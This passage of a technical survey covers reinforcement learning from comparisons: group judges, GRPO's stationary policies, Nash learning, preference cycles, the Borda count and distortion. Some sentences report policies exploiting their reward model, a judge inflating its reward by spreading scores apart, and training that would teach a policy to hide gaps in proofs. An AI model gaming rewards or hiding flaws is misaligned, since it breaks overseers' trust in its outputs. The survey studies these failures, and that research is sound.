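| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| Judge ranking the group | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

All the rewards worked well for translation into English. For other target languages, the policy learned to answer in English when trained with the separate scores or the Bradley–Terry rewards. A fluent English sentence may look fine on its own, but it stands out beside a translation in the right language. The group judge avoided the problem even though it, too, had trained only on Chinese and English.

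BLEURT, which scores each translation separately against a correct one, also avoided it and came within 2.4 points of the group judge on translation out of English. A good standard of comparison may therefore matter more than whether it comes from the rest of the group. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still rewards the best translation in a group when all of them are poor. They trained their judge on groups of two to four translations and expect it to be less accurate with much larger groups.

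### Learning from pairs but scoring one at a time

If comparisons are mainly valuable as training data for the judge, the judge may not need to make any during reinforcement learning. Bradley–Terry models already work this way, but they score answers without reasoning. *J1* (2025) trained a judge that reasons about one answer at a time, and the only training labels were which answer in each pair was better. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) developed the approach further to save computation.

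For each pair in the training data, the judge reads the preferred and rejected answers separately, four times each, and writes a critique and a score each time. A reading of the preferred answer earns +1 if its score is above the average for the rejected answer, and −1 otherwise. A reading of the rejected answer earns +1 if its score is below the average for the preferred one. In the best version, the score must differ from the other answer's average by a wider margin to earn +1 when people strongly preferred one answer.

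Suppose the judge's critiques give the preferred answer scores of 7, 8, 5 and 8, and the rejected answer 6, 4, 7 and 5. The averages are 7 and 5.5. With no extra margin, a critique gets +1 if its score falls on the correct side of the other answer's average, and −1 otherwise. The critique that gave the preferred answer 5 and the one that gave the rejected answer 7 therefore get −1, and the other six get +1. GRPO then makes the critiques that got +1 more likely. The researchers tried using the Bradley–Terry probability as the reward, but training collapsed because the judge could always increase its reward by pushing the scores further apart.

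The 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on about 21,000 pairs, averaged 77.2% accuracy on four benchmarks. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised this to 81.4%, partly by breaking ties. The best pairwise judge averaged 81.8%. On two of the benchmarks, Song and colleagues also compared judges trained on the same filtered data. Their judge, which scores answers separately, reached 77.1%, almost matching a pairwise judge at 77.7% and beating a Bradley–Terry model at 71.6%.

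Scoring each answer in a group of eight once takes eight calls to the judge, while comparing every pair once takes 28. In one experiment, the pairwise judge RRM made 32 comparisons for a group of this size. Judging took 210 seconds per training step with absolute scoring, compared with 560 seconds with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. Averaging several scores per answer reduces this advantage. With eight scores per answer, a group of eight takes 64 calls, and scoring needs fewer calls than comparing every pair once only in groups of more than 17.

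The researchers then used the judges to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on general questions and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. With one score per answer, the policy's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than with RRM or a Bradley–Terry model. With four scores per answer, which took about as much compute as the pairwise judges, accuracy reached 56.6% and also exceeded the result with RM-R1. Since the exam has an answer key, these gains can't come from answers that merely score well with a judge. But questions with a known correct answer suit separate scoring, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would do as well on style or creative writing.

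### Use in large-scale training

Several companies have adopted comparative judges for tasks without checkable answers. In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance used one for creative writing and summaries, taking the judge's probability of preferring an answer as the reward. ByteDance reports that this made training more stable when the same run also included problems with checkable answers. It suggests that a comparative judge produces fewer extreme scores, so its rewards combine better with right-or-wrong ones.

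A common method is to compare each answer with a fixed reference answer. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the e-commerce company Shopee gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that also compares answers with a fixed reference, but lowers its confidence in a win when the answer is too long.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* compared responses in a circle to avoid comparing every pair, but *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) went back to all pairs to get a more accurate signal. Both also add rewards for brevity. While Nemotron 3 Nano was training, its responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning that the judge never saw, so a better judge of final answers wouldn't have prevented the growth.

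The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusual in comparing several kinds of reward from a language-model judge. When the judge scored answers separately, the scores in each group spanned only about a quarter of the available range. A graded preference, based on the judge's confidence, gave nearly full marks for tiny improvements. Plain verdicts comparing each answer with a reference answer worked best. For each prompt, the policy's answers appeared in the same position, so any bias towards that position affected the whole group equally.

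The first version of Beam's training improved early, then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit its reward model. The second soon stopped improving, while the final version improved throughout. Beam's developers predicted from automated comparisons that it would beat another model, GLM 5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time.

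## What a policy trained on relative rewards converges to

A single update based only on the order of answers can raise the true reward, but the policy that repeated updates converge to can depend on more than the order. Without a KL penalty, a policy that can set the probability of each answer separately converges to always giving the answer with the highest reward, so the correct order leads it to the best answer. A KL penalty stops the policy before that point, at a mixture of answers that depends on the sizes of the reward differences.

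### The optimum with a KL penalty

For one prompt, the policy maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this solution as classical. To see why it is the best, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

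β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt multiplies every term, and Z, by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. The differences remain in the formula, because the odds of one answer against another are

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β).

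If β is 1 and the reference policy gives both answers equally often, a reward gap of 1 makes the better answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 3 makes it 20 times as likely. The table applies the formula to the three summaries of the beach post under the same assumptions.

| Rewards | Worst summary | Middle summary | Best summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7, 8 | 0.2% | 26.8% | 73.0% |
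| 12, 17, 18 | 0.2% | 26.8% | 73.0% |
| 1, 2, 3 (ranks) | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 4, 49, 64 (squares) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

All four rows have the same order, but they lead to three different policies.

When the rewards are Bradley–Terry scores, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes the resulting policy as a weighted geometric average of the reference policy, with weight 1, and the distribution of people's choices, with weight 1/β. A weak penalty (small β) therefore makes the policy almost always write what a moderate majority of people prefer. For example, if 73% of people choose the fuller of two summaries and the reference policy writes each equally often, the trained policy writes the fuller one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1.

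### Where GRPO settles

GRPO with a KL penalty generally ends up somewhere else. Vojnovic and Yun looked for its *stationary policies*, the ones that a further round of training would leave unchanged. They found that any answer the policy still gives must satisfy

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the average advantage of answer y in groups whose other answers come from π. This formula uses the advantage instead of the reward, and a fraction instead of an exponential.

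The fraction comes from how GRPO estimates its penalty. The estimate is correct on average when the samples come from the current policy, but training follows its gradient, which matches the gradient of a different penalty, the reverse divergence KL(π_ref, π). This divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving one of the reference's answers approaches zero. Vojnovic and Yun say it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended this.

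For groups of two, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the objective is, apart from constants, the probability of beating an answer from the previous policy. A(y) is the answer's chance of winning minus its chance of losing, and the formula requires it to be less than β. So at β = 0.04, any answer the policy still gives can win at most 52% of comparisons with the policy's own answers, counting ties as half a win.

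If there are only two possible answers, the equation has an exact solution. Let γ be the chance that *a* beats *b* minus the chance that *b* beats *a*, and let c = β/γ. For groups of two,

π(a) = ½ [1 − c + √((1 − c)² + 4c π_ref(a))],

which is always at least 1 − β/γ. For very large groups, the better answer's probability is at least 1/(1 + β²). The table compares the resulting policies when the reference gives the better answer 25% of the time, the rewards contain no noise, and β is 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun cite from Hugging Face's training library.

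| Reward gap | Standard formula | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 97% | 99.9% |

When there are only two possible answers, GRPO leads to the same policy whether the difference between their rewards is negligible or large. In large groups, this happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is proportional to that difference. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty by it. As the policy concentrates on one answer, the rewards in a group vary less, so the penalty weakens when it is needed to hold the policy back. With three or more answers, the relative spacing of the rewards still affects the resulting policy in large groups.

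Noise restores some dependence on the size of the difference. If the better answer wins only 60% of comparisons, γ is 0.2, and GRPO with groups of two gives that answer 86% of the time instead of 97%.

Two changes to GRPO restore the standard formula, apart from a small adjustment to β: correcting the penalty so that its gradient matches that of the intended KL divergence, and dropping the division by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun's analysis omits GRPO's limits on the size of each update. It also assumes that the policy can treat every prompt separately, so it doesn't cover trade-offs between prompts.

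### Nash learning from human feedback

All these formulas assume that each answer has its own reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first to the second. The paper treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy answers the prompt, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other policy's.

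The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π = argmax_π min_π′ P(π beats π′).

In the version with a KL penalty, each player pays for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π)/β) / Z,

which is the standard formula with the reward replaced by the answer's win rate against the policy itself. The policy appears on both sides, so training has to find it by repeated adjustment.

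Simple adjustment rules can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Averaging all the past policies fixes this in theory, but storing many copies of a large language model takes too much memory. Nash-MD instead trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. If the win probabilities are exact and every answer has its own parameter, the KL divergence between the latest policy and the equilibrium is provably at most 8/[β²(T + 1)] after T steps.

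Munos and colleagues also tried the method on summarising Reddit posts, with a large language model as the judge. A policy trained only to beat the fixed starting policy did so 94% of the time, but it won 21% of comparisons with a policy trained against itself. Training a policy to beat one reference therefore doesn't ensure that it is hard for other policies to beat. A policy trained against a blend of itself and the reference did best with one eighth of the weight on the reference, and it won 60% of comparisons with an ordinary RLHF policy. Munos and colleagues caution that the two methods used different learned judges, so the result doesn't show that Nash learning is better.

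Later work relaxes some of the theory's assumptions. A KL penalty moves the equilibrium away from the original game's, so Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analysed a method with no penalty in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. They proved that it converges to the original equilibrium if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most such analyses assume the preferences are already known, although in practice each comparison costs money.

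### When preferences run in a circle

Nash learning differs most clearly from reward-based training when no set of scores fits the preferences. This can happen even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can match the majority preference on every pair.

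Munos and colleagues proved that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data. In a cycle, these averages depend on which answers people compared. The table shows the scores for the 70% cycle, assuming unlimited data in which both answers in each pair come from the same distribution.

| Answers in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Predicted chance that A beats B |
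|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C twice as common as the others | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | 40% |
| A twice as common | 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 55% |
| B twice as common | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 55% |

The true chance that A beats B is 70% in every row, but when C is common, B gets the highest score because it usually beats C. The researchers prove more generally that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly, changing how often each answer appears in the data changes the gaps between the best-fitting scores. A perfect preference model wouldn't have this problem, since the probability that people prefer A to B doesn't depend on how often anyone asks them. The accuracy of a preference model trained on limited data would still depend on the number of comparisons of each kind.

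These small gaps can have large effects on the policy. With the scores from the second row, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.04, the standard formula gives a policy that answers B more than 99% of the time, even though people would choose A over B 70% of the time. If the developers then collected new comparisons from that policy, most of the data would involve B, and A would get the highest score. Another round would favour C, so repeated training could cycle through the three answers indefinitely. The Nash equilibrium gives each answer one third of the time, and no policy beats that mixture more than half the time.

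Munos and colleagues also argue that mixing answers suits a varied population. In one example, three types of people each care about a different pair of answers, and their combined preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the population, maximising a Bradley–Terry reward without a penalty produces the same answer every time. Nash learning produces the three answers 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the time. A slight change in the population would switch the Bradley–Terry policy to a different answer but barely change the Nash policy.

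How often cycles matter is less clear. According to Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. They proved that with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. They also proved that the Nash policy mixes answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others by majority vote. With three raters, the probability that such a winner exists is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers.

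Those probabilities come from a random model of rankings, which includes the case where every ranking is equally likely. Real raters agree much more than that when one answer is correct and another is nonsense. A cycle among bad answers also counts towards the theorem, although it would hardly affect a policy that rarely gives those answers. The misfit Xing found in Chatbot Arena votes was small, which suggests that a single score loses little on average, at least for comparing whole models.

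### Reinforcement learning with several kinds of preference

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) introduces GPRL, which combines GRPO-style updates with the General Preference Model, a preference model that can represent cycles. The model places every answer as a point in each of several planes. Within a plane, one answer's score against another is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle between them, so three answers spaced evenly around a circle can each beat the next. The model then passes a weighted sum of the scores from all the planes through the logistic function to predict the probability that the first answer beats the second.

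For each prompt, GPRL works as follows:

1. The policy samples eight answers, and the preference model scores every pair in every plane.
2. For each plane, the method averages an answer's scores against the other seven.
3. It standardises these averages within each plane, so that a plane with large scores can't drown out the rest.
4. It adds up the results, using weights that depend on the prompt, to get the answer's advantage for a GRPO-style update.

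A monitor also tracks how much of the variation among answers comes from each plane. If one plane's share grows too much, which may mean the policy is exploiting it, the monitor reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way and compared it with GRPO using a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same preference data. AlpacaEval's win rate corrects for length.

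| Test | GRPO with Bradley–Terry | GPRL |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 41.92% | 56.51% |
| Arena-Hard v2, win rate | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.69 | 8.33 |
| WildBench, out of 100 | 35.41 | 37.98 |

GPRL's answers were also shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens against 1,893. The ability to represent cycles probably explains little of its lead. One plane is enough to represent a cycle, but GPRL scored 44.21% on AlpacaEval with one plane and 56.51% with three. Two older training methods did slightly worse on this test with the General Preference Model than with Bradley–Terry rewards. Keeping several kinds of preference separate until after standardisation seems to matter more. Standardising all the planes together lowered the score by about 4 points, and switching off the monitor lowered it by 3.67 points after three epochs and 8.65 after five.

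Umer and colleagues used a single starting model for these comparisons and an automated judge, GPT-4 Turbo, for the AlpacaEval results. They do not prove that training with the monitor converges, so it isn't known what policy GPRL would eventually reach.

### When raters disagree about what matters

Raters can be deeply divided even when their preferences form no cycle. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A to answer B, 40% strongly prefer B, and everyone picks the answer they prefer. A wins 60% of comparisons, so its Bradley–Terry score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than B's. If A is worth 1 point more than B to each supporter and 10 points less to each opponent, switching from B to A lowers average satisfaction by 3.4 points. With β = 0.04 and equal reference probabilities, the trained policy would still give A almost every time.

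Noisy choices can reveal some of this intensity. If each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with those values, supporters of A pick it only 73% of the time, and opponents almost never pick it. A then wins only 44% of comparisons, so B gets the higher score.

Strength of preference has a limited effect on pairwise comparisons, because an opponent can do no more than reject an option every time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people gain 1 point from an option and 30% lose M points. Supporters' votes for the option make up 51% of all votes, so it wins however large M is. The paper also shows that, when the differences between answers follow a Gaussian distribution, fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices weights each person by how variable their choices are, so people with strong preferences get less weight because they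 choose more consistently.

Aouad and colleagues propose training the reward model only to score the chosen option higher in each comparison, ignoring how confidently it predicts that choice. This ranks options correctly by average satisfaction if people's disagreements are symmetric around the average. In a simulated population without imposed symmetry, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It wouldn't help in the 70–30 example, where the disagreement is lopsided and the majority prefers the harmful option.

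### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if every pair of answers is equally common in the data, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's choices ranks the answers by their Borda count, which here means an answer's average probability of beating the alternatives. As in the cycle example, this is because the fitted scores have to reproduce average win rates. When there are more than two answers, the resulting ranking can differ from the majority's preference.

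*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this differs from majority rule. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green, so a majority puts blue first. But if a colour gets one point for each colour a person ranks below it, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a policy trained with a weak penalty would favour red. Without green, blue would win. An answer that nobody ranks first can therefore change which of the other answers the policy learns to give.

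Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little reading, but some students miss information they need to afford college.

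If the effects of hidden context vary independently and in the same way for every answer, the learned order matches the order of average satisfaction. But there is a proof that no method can guarantee the right order in general, even with unlimited comparisons. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. For instance, someone who wants A to win can rank its closest rival last.

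One study of hidden context used a dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the reward model's input didn't include which question they had been asked. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful content. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on the combined data. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of that range reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

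### How much average satisfaction training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad these losses can get. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that the person chooses between two answers with probability

P(a chosen over b) = σ(s[u(a) − u(b)]),

where u is the utility and s measures how sharply choices follow it. A method's *distortion* is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the trained policy gives people half the satisfaction they could have had.

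If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

however many people take part. The table gives this limit for three values of s.

| Sharpness s | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

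More reliable judges make the problem worse, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. The proof uses a small minority with intense preferences. With s = 5, suppose 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, so no method can tell which answer is special, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

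Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy. Standard RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most the square of the formula above and, when s is large, at least about s, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in s.

Gölz and colleagues demonstrate exponential distortion with three answers. Most comparisons involve an answer that the reference policy almost never gives, so the KL limit prevents the trained policy from choosing it. The policy has to choose between the other two, but their scores mainly reflect how each did against the first answer, so the worse one can score higher. This example needs a large mismatch between the answers people compared and those the reference policy gives, and the researchers leave open whether exponential distortion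 is possible without one. All these results describe the worst case, so they don't establish how much satisfaction is lost in ordinary training.

A policy can do better if it knows something about the user. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended the guarantee to every group in a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. Their method gives different mixtures of answers to people in different groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings for evaluation. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mixture. The benefit depends on group membership being informative about what people want.

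### Majority preference as an aim

Distortion counts as a failure only if the goal is to maximise average utility. That goal requires a common scale for different people's satisfaction, which comparisons don't provide. Asking people how strongly they feel would tempt them to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise the Borda count for underweighting strong preferences, but they also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Majority rule avoids that danger by counting everyone equally.

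Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend majority preference as the goal of training. They argue that if most people rank an answer first, the policy should give that answer, and that adding an irrelevant alternative shouldn't change the result. They recommend *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule that chooses a probabilistic mixture of options that no other mixture beats in a majority vote. If one option beats every other, the rule always chooses it, and if the preferences form a cycle, it mixes the options in the cycle. Nash learning without a KL penalty finds the same mixture.

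By this standard, ordinary RLHF is flawed because it uses the Borda count, which can choose red when most people want blue. Nash learning would fix that, but it would still give answer A to the population split 60–40 and leave out the Pell Grant. With only two answers, the Borda count and majority rule always agree. The case for majority preference is therefore strongest for matters such as tone or format, where the losing side gives up little, and much weaker when a mild convenience for the majority means a serious loss for a minority.

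## What comparisons leave out, and how absolute standards are added back

Comparing answers to the same prompt can rank them correctly without showing whether they are all excellent or all useless. The policy gradient doesn't depend on their absolute quality, but many decisions do. Developers can add this information back in several ways, each of which restores a different part of it.

### Decisions that need a level

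A reward model trained on comparisons can pick the best of 32 drafts of medical advice, but its scores alone can't show whether that draft is good enough to release. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Each prompt's scores can therefore be shifted by an arbitrary constant, so no single cut-off separates good advice from bad across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends checking such a model's accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure.

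Refusing raises the same problem. If judges only compare attempts at an answer, their choices don't show whether "I don't know" would have been better than any of the attempts. The problem also applies to safety limits. If one answer gives a complete recipe for a poison and another leaves out a step, a judge will prefer the second, and training will make that answer more likely even though both break the limit.

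Comparisons within a group can't show whether training is still improving the policy, because the average win rate in a group is one half however good the policy becomes. Comparing new answers with those of an earlier version shows the direction of change. But the policy soon beats a fixed opponent almost every time, so its win rate has little room to rise. If each version is compared with the last instead, and preferences are circular, each can beat the one before without any lasting improvement.

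Finally, developers often want to combine several rewards. Separate comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness give two sets of scores, but those scores don't show how much helpfulness is worth giving up for a safer answer, or how much safety is enough.

### Four wrong proofs

Suppose a policy writes four wrong proofs of a theorem. A judge scores them out of 10, and a valid proof needs at least 6. The table gives the advantages that four methods would assign, using GOPO's formula for the ranks.

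| Proof | Score | Correctness check | Ranks | Score minus group mean | Score minus pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves one step unproved | 4 | 0 | +2.00 | +1.5 | −2 |
| Covers only some cases | 3 | 0 | +0.67 | +0.5 | −3 |
| Assumes the conclusion | 2 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −4 |
| Proves a different theorem | 1 | 0 | −2.00 | −1.5 | −5 |

When a policy writes four proofs and all are wrong, a program that checks correctness gives them the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. Rewarding the proofs by rank makes the least bad one more likely, and so does subtracting the group mean from their scores.

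Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that a failed answer should never get a positive advantage. In one early batch of a GRPO run, 18% of the answers had failed but still got a positive advantage. Their method subtracts a pass mark instead of the group mean whenever the mean is below that mark, as in the last column. Once the mean rises above it, the method subtracts the mean as usual, so good answers are still compared with one another.

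If every group for a prompt falls below the pass mark, the pass mark acts as a constant baseline, which cancels out of the average update. If the policy could write only these four proofs, an exponential update would still make the first one more likely despite its minus sign, because its probability would shrink least before rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1. In a real model, pushing down all four also moves probability to proofs outside the group, but this effect averages out over many groups.

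The experiments fit this analysis. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant of 0 or 1 when training on science questions. With 0, the policy learned only from right answers, and with 1, only from wrong ones. Both versions were about as accurate as standard GRPO, although earlier work had found an advantage in learning only from wrong answers.

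Garg and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models to judge which of two solutions was correct. On the kind of problem used in training, their method's average accuracy was about 1.5 points below GRPO's. It was 1.5 points above GRPO's when models trained on code were tested on mathematics, and 0.2 points above when models trained on mathematics were tested on code. A pass mark may make updates more cautious in ways that help a little on new tasks, but these results give no sign that GRPO's reinforcement of failed answers does serious damage.

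### When the least bad answer is worth learning from

Learning from the least bad proof can help if the judge orders the proofs correctly. The covariance argument applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, so a suitable small update raises the average quality of the proofs. In the rare group that contains a valid proof, that proof ranks first.

Comparisons can also be informative when pass-or-fail labels are not. In a mathematical example from *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026), a learner estimates the centre of a bell curve from samples. If every sample is labelled positive, the labels add no information beyond the samples, but comparisons between samples let the learner find the centre much faster.

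In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can learn from wrong answers alone. One task was to find the shortest path through a network. If the shortest path has length 4, an answer of 5 is less wrong than an answer of 6. The researchers had GPT-4o score wrong answers, kept the pairs with the widest gaps in score, and used Direct Preference Optimization to train Llama 3 8B on 4,000 of those pairs.

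Training on pairs of wrong answers raised accuracy by 7 points on average over four tasks. Nearly all of the gain came from the two open-ended tasks, with accuracy rising from 14.2% to 30.3% on shortest paths and from 2.7% to 12.9% on short biographies. The two multiple-choice tasks gained 1 point or less. Right answers were still more useful when available. On the three tasks where the researchers tried both methods, training on pairs of one right and one wrong answer raised accuracy by 13 points, compared with 6 for pairs of wrong answers.

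The argument fails if the judge gets the order wrong, and wrong answers are hard to order. The methods that Yao and colleagues tried had an average accuracy of 55%. GPT-4o ordered 56% of pairs correctly when it compared the answers directly. When it scored the answers instead, it ordered 71% correctly among the tenth of pairs with the widest score gaps. If the errors were random, a judge with 55% accuracy would preserve only 10% of the gain from a perfect judge, and one with 71% accuracy would preserve 42%.

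Errors in judging proofs are unlikely to be random. A judge can prefer a proof with a hidden gap to one where the gap is stated openly, and a policy trained on such judgements would learn to hide gaps.

Yao and colleagues also found that ordering the pairs by their distance from the known right answer raised accuracy by only 5 points, less than GPT-4o's imperfect ordering did. The covariance argument doesn't explain this result, so some of the improvement may have come from choosing pairs with clear differences, or from practice on the tasks.

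*Learning from Failures* (2026) uses failed answers to train the policy to make corrections, instead of ranking the answers against one another. The policy can then learn from a failed proof without treating it as a good example.

### Letting judges reject every answer

The simplest way to find out whether any answer is acceptable is to let judges say that none is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* included a label for pairs in which neither answer was valid, but its developers removed those pairs before training. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use such labels to fix the zero point of the reward. Their model gives "none of these" a score of 0 and sets the probability of choosing answer *i* to

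e^R(i) / (1 + Σ e^R(j)),

where R is an answer's score and the sum runs over all the answers on offer. The 1 stands for rejecting everything, since e⁰ = 1. An answer with a positive score is more likely to be chosen than rejected when a judge sees it alone.

The table gives the predicted choices for two pairs of answers. The gap between the scores is 1 in both.

| Scores | Choose the better | Choose the worse | Reject both |
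|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| −2 and −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% |

Judges forced to pick one answer would choose the better one 73% of the time in both rows. Letting them reject both answers separates an acceptable pair from a bad one. The rejection rate also tracks progress, because it falls as the policy improves. Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the data to make rejections less common, since this would shift the zero point.

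This restores the judge's standard, which may vary from prompt to prompt. People may accept a mediocre poem but reject tax advice with one small error, so a score of 1 doesn't necessarily mean the same quality in both cases.

Even with a zero point, picking the best of many answers is risky on hard prompts. The more bad answers a policy samples, the more likely the reward model is to overrate one of them. Rho and Lee showed this with a small language model that continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier decided whether each continuation was positive enough to accept. With one sample per prompt, the reward model wrongly accepted 104 answers over 1,000 prompts. When it picked the best of 32, it wrongly accepted 210, even though the chosen answers were better on average.

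The remedy is to raise the pass mark as the number of samples grows. If the reward model rejects 90% of the answers to hard prompts, it will reject all 32 samples only 3% of the time. To reject all 32 samples 90% of the time, the pass mark has to be high enough to reject 99.7% of single answers. With higher pass marks and two batches of 16 samples, wrong acceptances fell to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The simulated judges followed the model's assumptions about errors exactly, so results from human judges would probably be less tidy.

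Refusal can also be one of the answers in the comparison. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for questions about legal documents. Abstaining is preferred if the question can't be answered from the supplied documents, and an attempted answer is preferred if it can. These pairs can teach a reward model when to refuse, but someone must first decide whether each question is answerable, which is an absolute judgement.

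### Putting different prompts on one scale

If enough comparisons linked answers to different prompts, the 33,000 or so free constants in InstructGPT's data, one per prompt, would be reduced to a single constant shared by all prompts. A developer could then see which prompts the policy answers worst. The comparisons still couldn't show whether all the answers are bad, because the shared constant would remain undetermined. To find out, the developer would need to include at least one answer of known quality in the comparisons.

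Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason, which is that annotators make fewer mistakes on them. In their example, the quality of answers to a prompt follows a bell curve, and annotators judge 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality does between answers to one prompt, comparing across prompts doubles the variance in quality and raises accuracy to 72.5%. They prove that cross-prompt comparisons are at least as accurate on average as same-prompt ones whenever quality follows a symmetric, single-peaked curve with the same shape for every prompt.

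The proof assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the difference in quality, no matter how different the two prompts are. The researchers tested reward models only on choosing among answers to the same prompt, so their experiments don't show whether the scores for different prompts were on a common scale.

### Quality levels and checklists

Annotators can also label an answer's rough quality directly. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026), the reward model predicts how likely an answer is to deserve each rating from 1 to 9. Training on preferences alone pushes the chosen answer towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, whatever their actual quality. The researchers therefore add labels of bad, normal or good, which steer the ratings into the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The better of two bad answers should then get a 2 or a 3.

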